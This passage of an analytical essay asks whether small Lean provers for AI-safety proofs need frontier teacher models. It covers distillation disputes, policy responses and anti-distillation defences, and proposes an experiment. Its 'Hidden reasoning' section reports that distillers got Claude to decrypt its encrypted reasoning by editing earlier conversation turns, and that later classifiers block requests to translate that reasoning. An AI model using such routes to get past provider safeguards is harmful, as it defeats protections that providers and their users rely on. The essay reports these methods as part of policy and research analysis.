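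The best argument that the frontier teacher can be replaced is that no model stays at the frontier for long. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far behind the models of late 2026, yet they were good enough to start the training of strong provers. An earlier pipeline that Leang and colleagues built on used GPT-4 to translate problems into Lean, but for Pythagoras-Prover they used Goedel's open autoformaliser. Most of the other models that produced their data were also open, with around 30 billion parameters or fewer. They also made fine-tuning cheaper by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, although their reinforcement learning required training all the parameters.

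This shows that older frontier models can teach contest mathematics, but safety proofs may need a stronger teacher. On the verification theorems in the previous section, the best specialised prover nearly always failed at the first attempt, while an agent built on Anthropic's Fable 5 settled almost all of them. A teacher from early 2025 would probably have produced few correct proofs of that kind to learn from. Open models may well catch up within a year or two, so the dependence on frontier models could be temporary. It would still matter if the systems that need verifying kept getting more complicated.

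### The case against

A student model learns what its teacher shows it, but safety work keeps moving to new subjects. Strong open provers for contest mathematics already existed before Goedel-Code-Prover, but its developers still used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to teach their 8B model about programs. Someone defending replacement could answer that this was one more round of teaching, after which the 8B model solved far more of the tasks than DeepSeek's 671B prover did. If verification consists of a few large subjects, a few rounds might be enough. If every project brings its own definitions, each might need a new round, and the calculation above would then apply to each project separately. At the same prices, a project with 20,000 proofs would not justify its own round.

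New versions of Lean cause a milder form of the same problem. When a theorem is renamed, a prover almost never writes the new name, so it learns the name slowly from practice. A search tool or an error message can get around this by showing the model the new name. Retraining also seems manageable, since Gobble-Prover retrained two small provers on a recent version of Lean with only a few thousand examples and a short round of reinforcement learning.

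Problems that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with. Planning was the part of the work at which small provers did worst, and it is what an unusual theorem is most likely to require. A user could send only the failures to a frontier model, which would keep most of the work local. But a safety case usually needs all of its proofs. Suppose it has 200 separate obligations (statements that somebody must prove) and a small prover has a 98% chance of proving each one, independently. The chance that it proves all of them is

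$$0.98^{200} \approx 1.8\%.$$

So even a very good small prover would almost always need help with at least one proof. If a frontier model provides that help, it does only about 2% of the proofs, but the certificate can't be finished without them. Human experts could do the difficult proofs instead, if the project could wait.

### Terms of use and the disputes of 2026

Anyone who needs a new teacher model also needs permission to train on its outputs. Anthropic's terms prohibit what it calls illicit distillation, according to its *Preserved thinking*. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation in general as a legitimate and widely used method, and gives the example of laboratories making smaller versions of their own models.

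That post, from February 2026, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had both helped make the small provers of 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

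According to Anthropic's post, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Kimina-Prover had openly described asking Claude for much the same thing, with finished Lean proofs. Anthropic doesn't mention Kimina-Prover, whose 20,000 traces are few compared with the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot AI. But a team that repeated Kimina-Prover's method today would be sending the kind of request that Anthropic has built tools to detect.

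The American government has mostly responded with warnings and proposals:

- By late July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.
- In September, three security agencies published an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It recommends sharing information about suspects and subtly altering the answers they receive.
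- In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the national standards institute, NIST, write guidance on the problem, as Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported.
- By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese model company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

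The wording of the Model Theft Act could matter to people who train provers. Critics think it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes their alternative, in which the law would apply only when someone combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source and safety research. A university group that paid for its own account and published its method would then probably have little to fear from the law, though the provider could still enforce its contract.

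### Hidden reasoning

Providers have also made their models harder to learn from. Claude reasons before it answers, and Anthropic sends this reasoning to developers in encrypted form. Developers return it with their next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. For its newest models and for many accounts, Anthropic now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation, instructions and tools as before. If anything has changed, the request fails, or Claude answers without seeing the old reasoning.

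Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds details. Classifiers block requests such as translating the model's hidden reasoning into another language, and wrongly flag fewer than one request in 1,000. Accounts that persist get tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. Some honest developers have had to rewrite their software, and Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

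In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full, hidden reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The full reasoning helped, but a student can still learn a great deal from summaries alone.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, made a similar comparison in mathematics. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it on different kinds of output and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH dataset:

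| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning summaries, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning summaries, GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full reasoning, an open 7B model | about 57% | 15.17% |

On the word problems, the student improved a lot when trained on summaries but hardly at all when trained on bare answers. On MATH, bare answers were enough for most of the improvement. The untrained scores are so low that the student may often have failed to answer in the expected format, so some of the gains may be in format rather than mathematics. The last row is the most useful for a developer without access to a frontier model. An open teacher with 7 billion parameters, whose full reasoning anyone can read, did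 about as well as three commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that change the teacher's wording so that its output is less useful for training. The strongest existing method cut the student's GSM8K score from about 57% to 34%. But that student gave every example the same weight. A more careful one can estimate the value v of each example, meaning how much training on it would improve performance on a separate set of problems, and then weight it in proportion to

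$$e^{\eta v},$$

where η controls how selective the student is. With η = 0.5, an example with a value of 2 gets about 2.7 times the weight of an example with a value of 0. This student reached 52% despite the defence. The defence also lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 87% to 82% and made it almost three times as slow. A cheaper defence that Allouah and colleagues designed held the careful student to 49%, with the teacher taking about 1.6 times as long.

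Hiding reasoning probably protects less in Lean than in ordinary mathematics. The final answer to a Lean problem is the whole proof, rather than a single number as in a word problem, and a provider can't withhold it from a customer who asked for it. The developer can then get another model to explain the proof, as Kimina's team did with Claude. In early 2025 they found no other model that did this well enough, but an open model of late 2026 might. The crudest version of the agencies' advice, secretly breaking the proof, would also fail because Lean would reject it. Lean would still accept a valid proof that was needlessly long or came with misleading reasoning.

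### Open-weight teachers

If the teacher is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, developers can see all of its reasoning, and nobody can cut off their access to a copy they already have. They also have much better open-weight teachers to choose from than they did in 2025. Leanstral 1.5 writes strong Lean proofs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a powerful general model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the new policy debate that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 set off in Washington.

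Future access to teacher models is less certain. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models. It adds that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. These changes wouldn't affect existing provers, but they could affect the training of new ones.

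An open teacher may also have been trained on a closed model's outputs. According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train V3 and R1, and Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, a developer who switches from Claude to Kimi K3 still depends on Claude indirectly.

The advisory is weaker evidence about the provers of 2025. The models it says DeepSeek copied include GPT-5, released a little over three months after DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Older ones, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have influenced DeepSeek-V3, which planned the prover's proofs. But the copied skills it lists include legal work, question answering and writing, not mathematics or Lean. The episodes it describes at Alibaba date from late 2025, after the Kimina and Goedel teams had already built provers on Qwen models. According to the advisory, Moonshot AI's campaign began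 no later than mid-2025, but Kimi k1.5 had already contributed to Kimina-Prover by April. Earlier copying is possible, but the advisory doesn't establish that the provers' skills in mathematics or Lean came from American models.

### Could the provers have existed without a frontier model?

The family histories show what developers did, but they may have had other options. Claude produced 20,000 traces for Kimina-Prover. If a person who knew both mathematics and Lean needed an hour for each, writing them would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 50,000 translations for Goedel's autoformaliser. People translated the PutnamBench problems at a rate of 25 minutes each, and at that rate the translations would take another ten years or so. A team of 20 could do both in a year. Finding 20 such people would be difficult, but a government programme could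 afford them.

By this estimate, frontier models saved the developers time and money on contest mathematics but were not strictly necessary. The estimate leaves out the base models, which learned from enormous amounts of text and code. It also applies only to what the 2025 provers can do. Writing example proofs about operating systems by hand would take far longer, because they are longer and fewer people can write them.

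For guaranteed safe AI, a better question may be how strong a model somebody has to build. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to give proof work to AI systems below the most dangerous level, but their proposal allows for large models to exist. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a strong enough teacher, developers could in principle have stopped building stronger models after it and still had good small provers. If the proofs that safety requires can only be learned from the strongest models of late 2026, somebody still has to build those models, and small provers only make it possible to run fewer of them afterwards.

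### An experiment that would separate the claims

*Kimina-Prover Preview* reports something close to a test of a teacher's contribution. Versions of the model trained on Kimi k1.5's informal reasoning as well as the formal examples did significantly better during reinforcement learning than versions trained without it. The paper gives no figures, and both groups had Claude's traces.

A proper test would train the same small base model in four ways:

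| Version | Examples before practice |
|---|---|
| Human | Proofs from Mathlib and other human-written projects |
| Old teacher | The same, plus proofs and reasoning from a general model of early 2025 |
| Open teacher | The same human proofs, plus output from an open model of 2026 |
| Frontier teacher | The same human proofs, plus output from the best closed model available |

Each version would then practise on the same theorems, with the same version of Lean and amount of compute. The base model would need a well-documented training history. Alibaba's small Qwen3 models would be a poor choice because they had already learned from larger models, so even the version trained on human data would have had a larger model as a teacher.

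The test problems should be new safety obligations from software projects that none of the models could have seen, with the projects' own definitions. Experts would write the statements so that the test measured proving rather than translation. They would also plant faults in some of the programs to test whether a prover can disprove false claims as well as prove true ones. With 1,000 obligations and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about four percentage points between two versions, so the test could detect only gaps somewhat larger than that. Repeating each training run three times would help separate the teacher's effect from luck in training. Numina's reinforcement learning on its 1.7B model took two days on eight chips. At that rate, the 12 practice runs would take 24 days, not including the time to generate the teachers' examples.

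If the human version matched the others, developers could train provers for this work without any frontier model. If it started behind but caught up with more practice, the main benefit of the teachers would be saving computing time. If students of the old and open teachers did as well as the frontier teacher's student, a developer would need a good teacher but not the newest. If only the frontier teacher's student did well, developers would still need a frontier model to train the prover, but not to run it.

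The last stage would test whether the models still depend on the teacher. The researchers would move all four versions to a new Lean release and a new kind of system, for example from file-handling code to a machine controller. They would first allow only practice with Lean, then give each version more examples from its original source. To estimate how often a developer has to go back to the teacher, they would measure how much new teaching each version needed to recover its earlier success rate.
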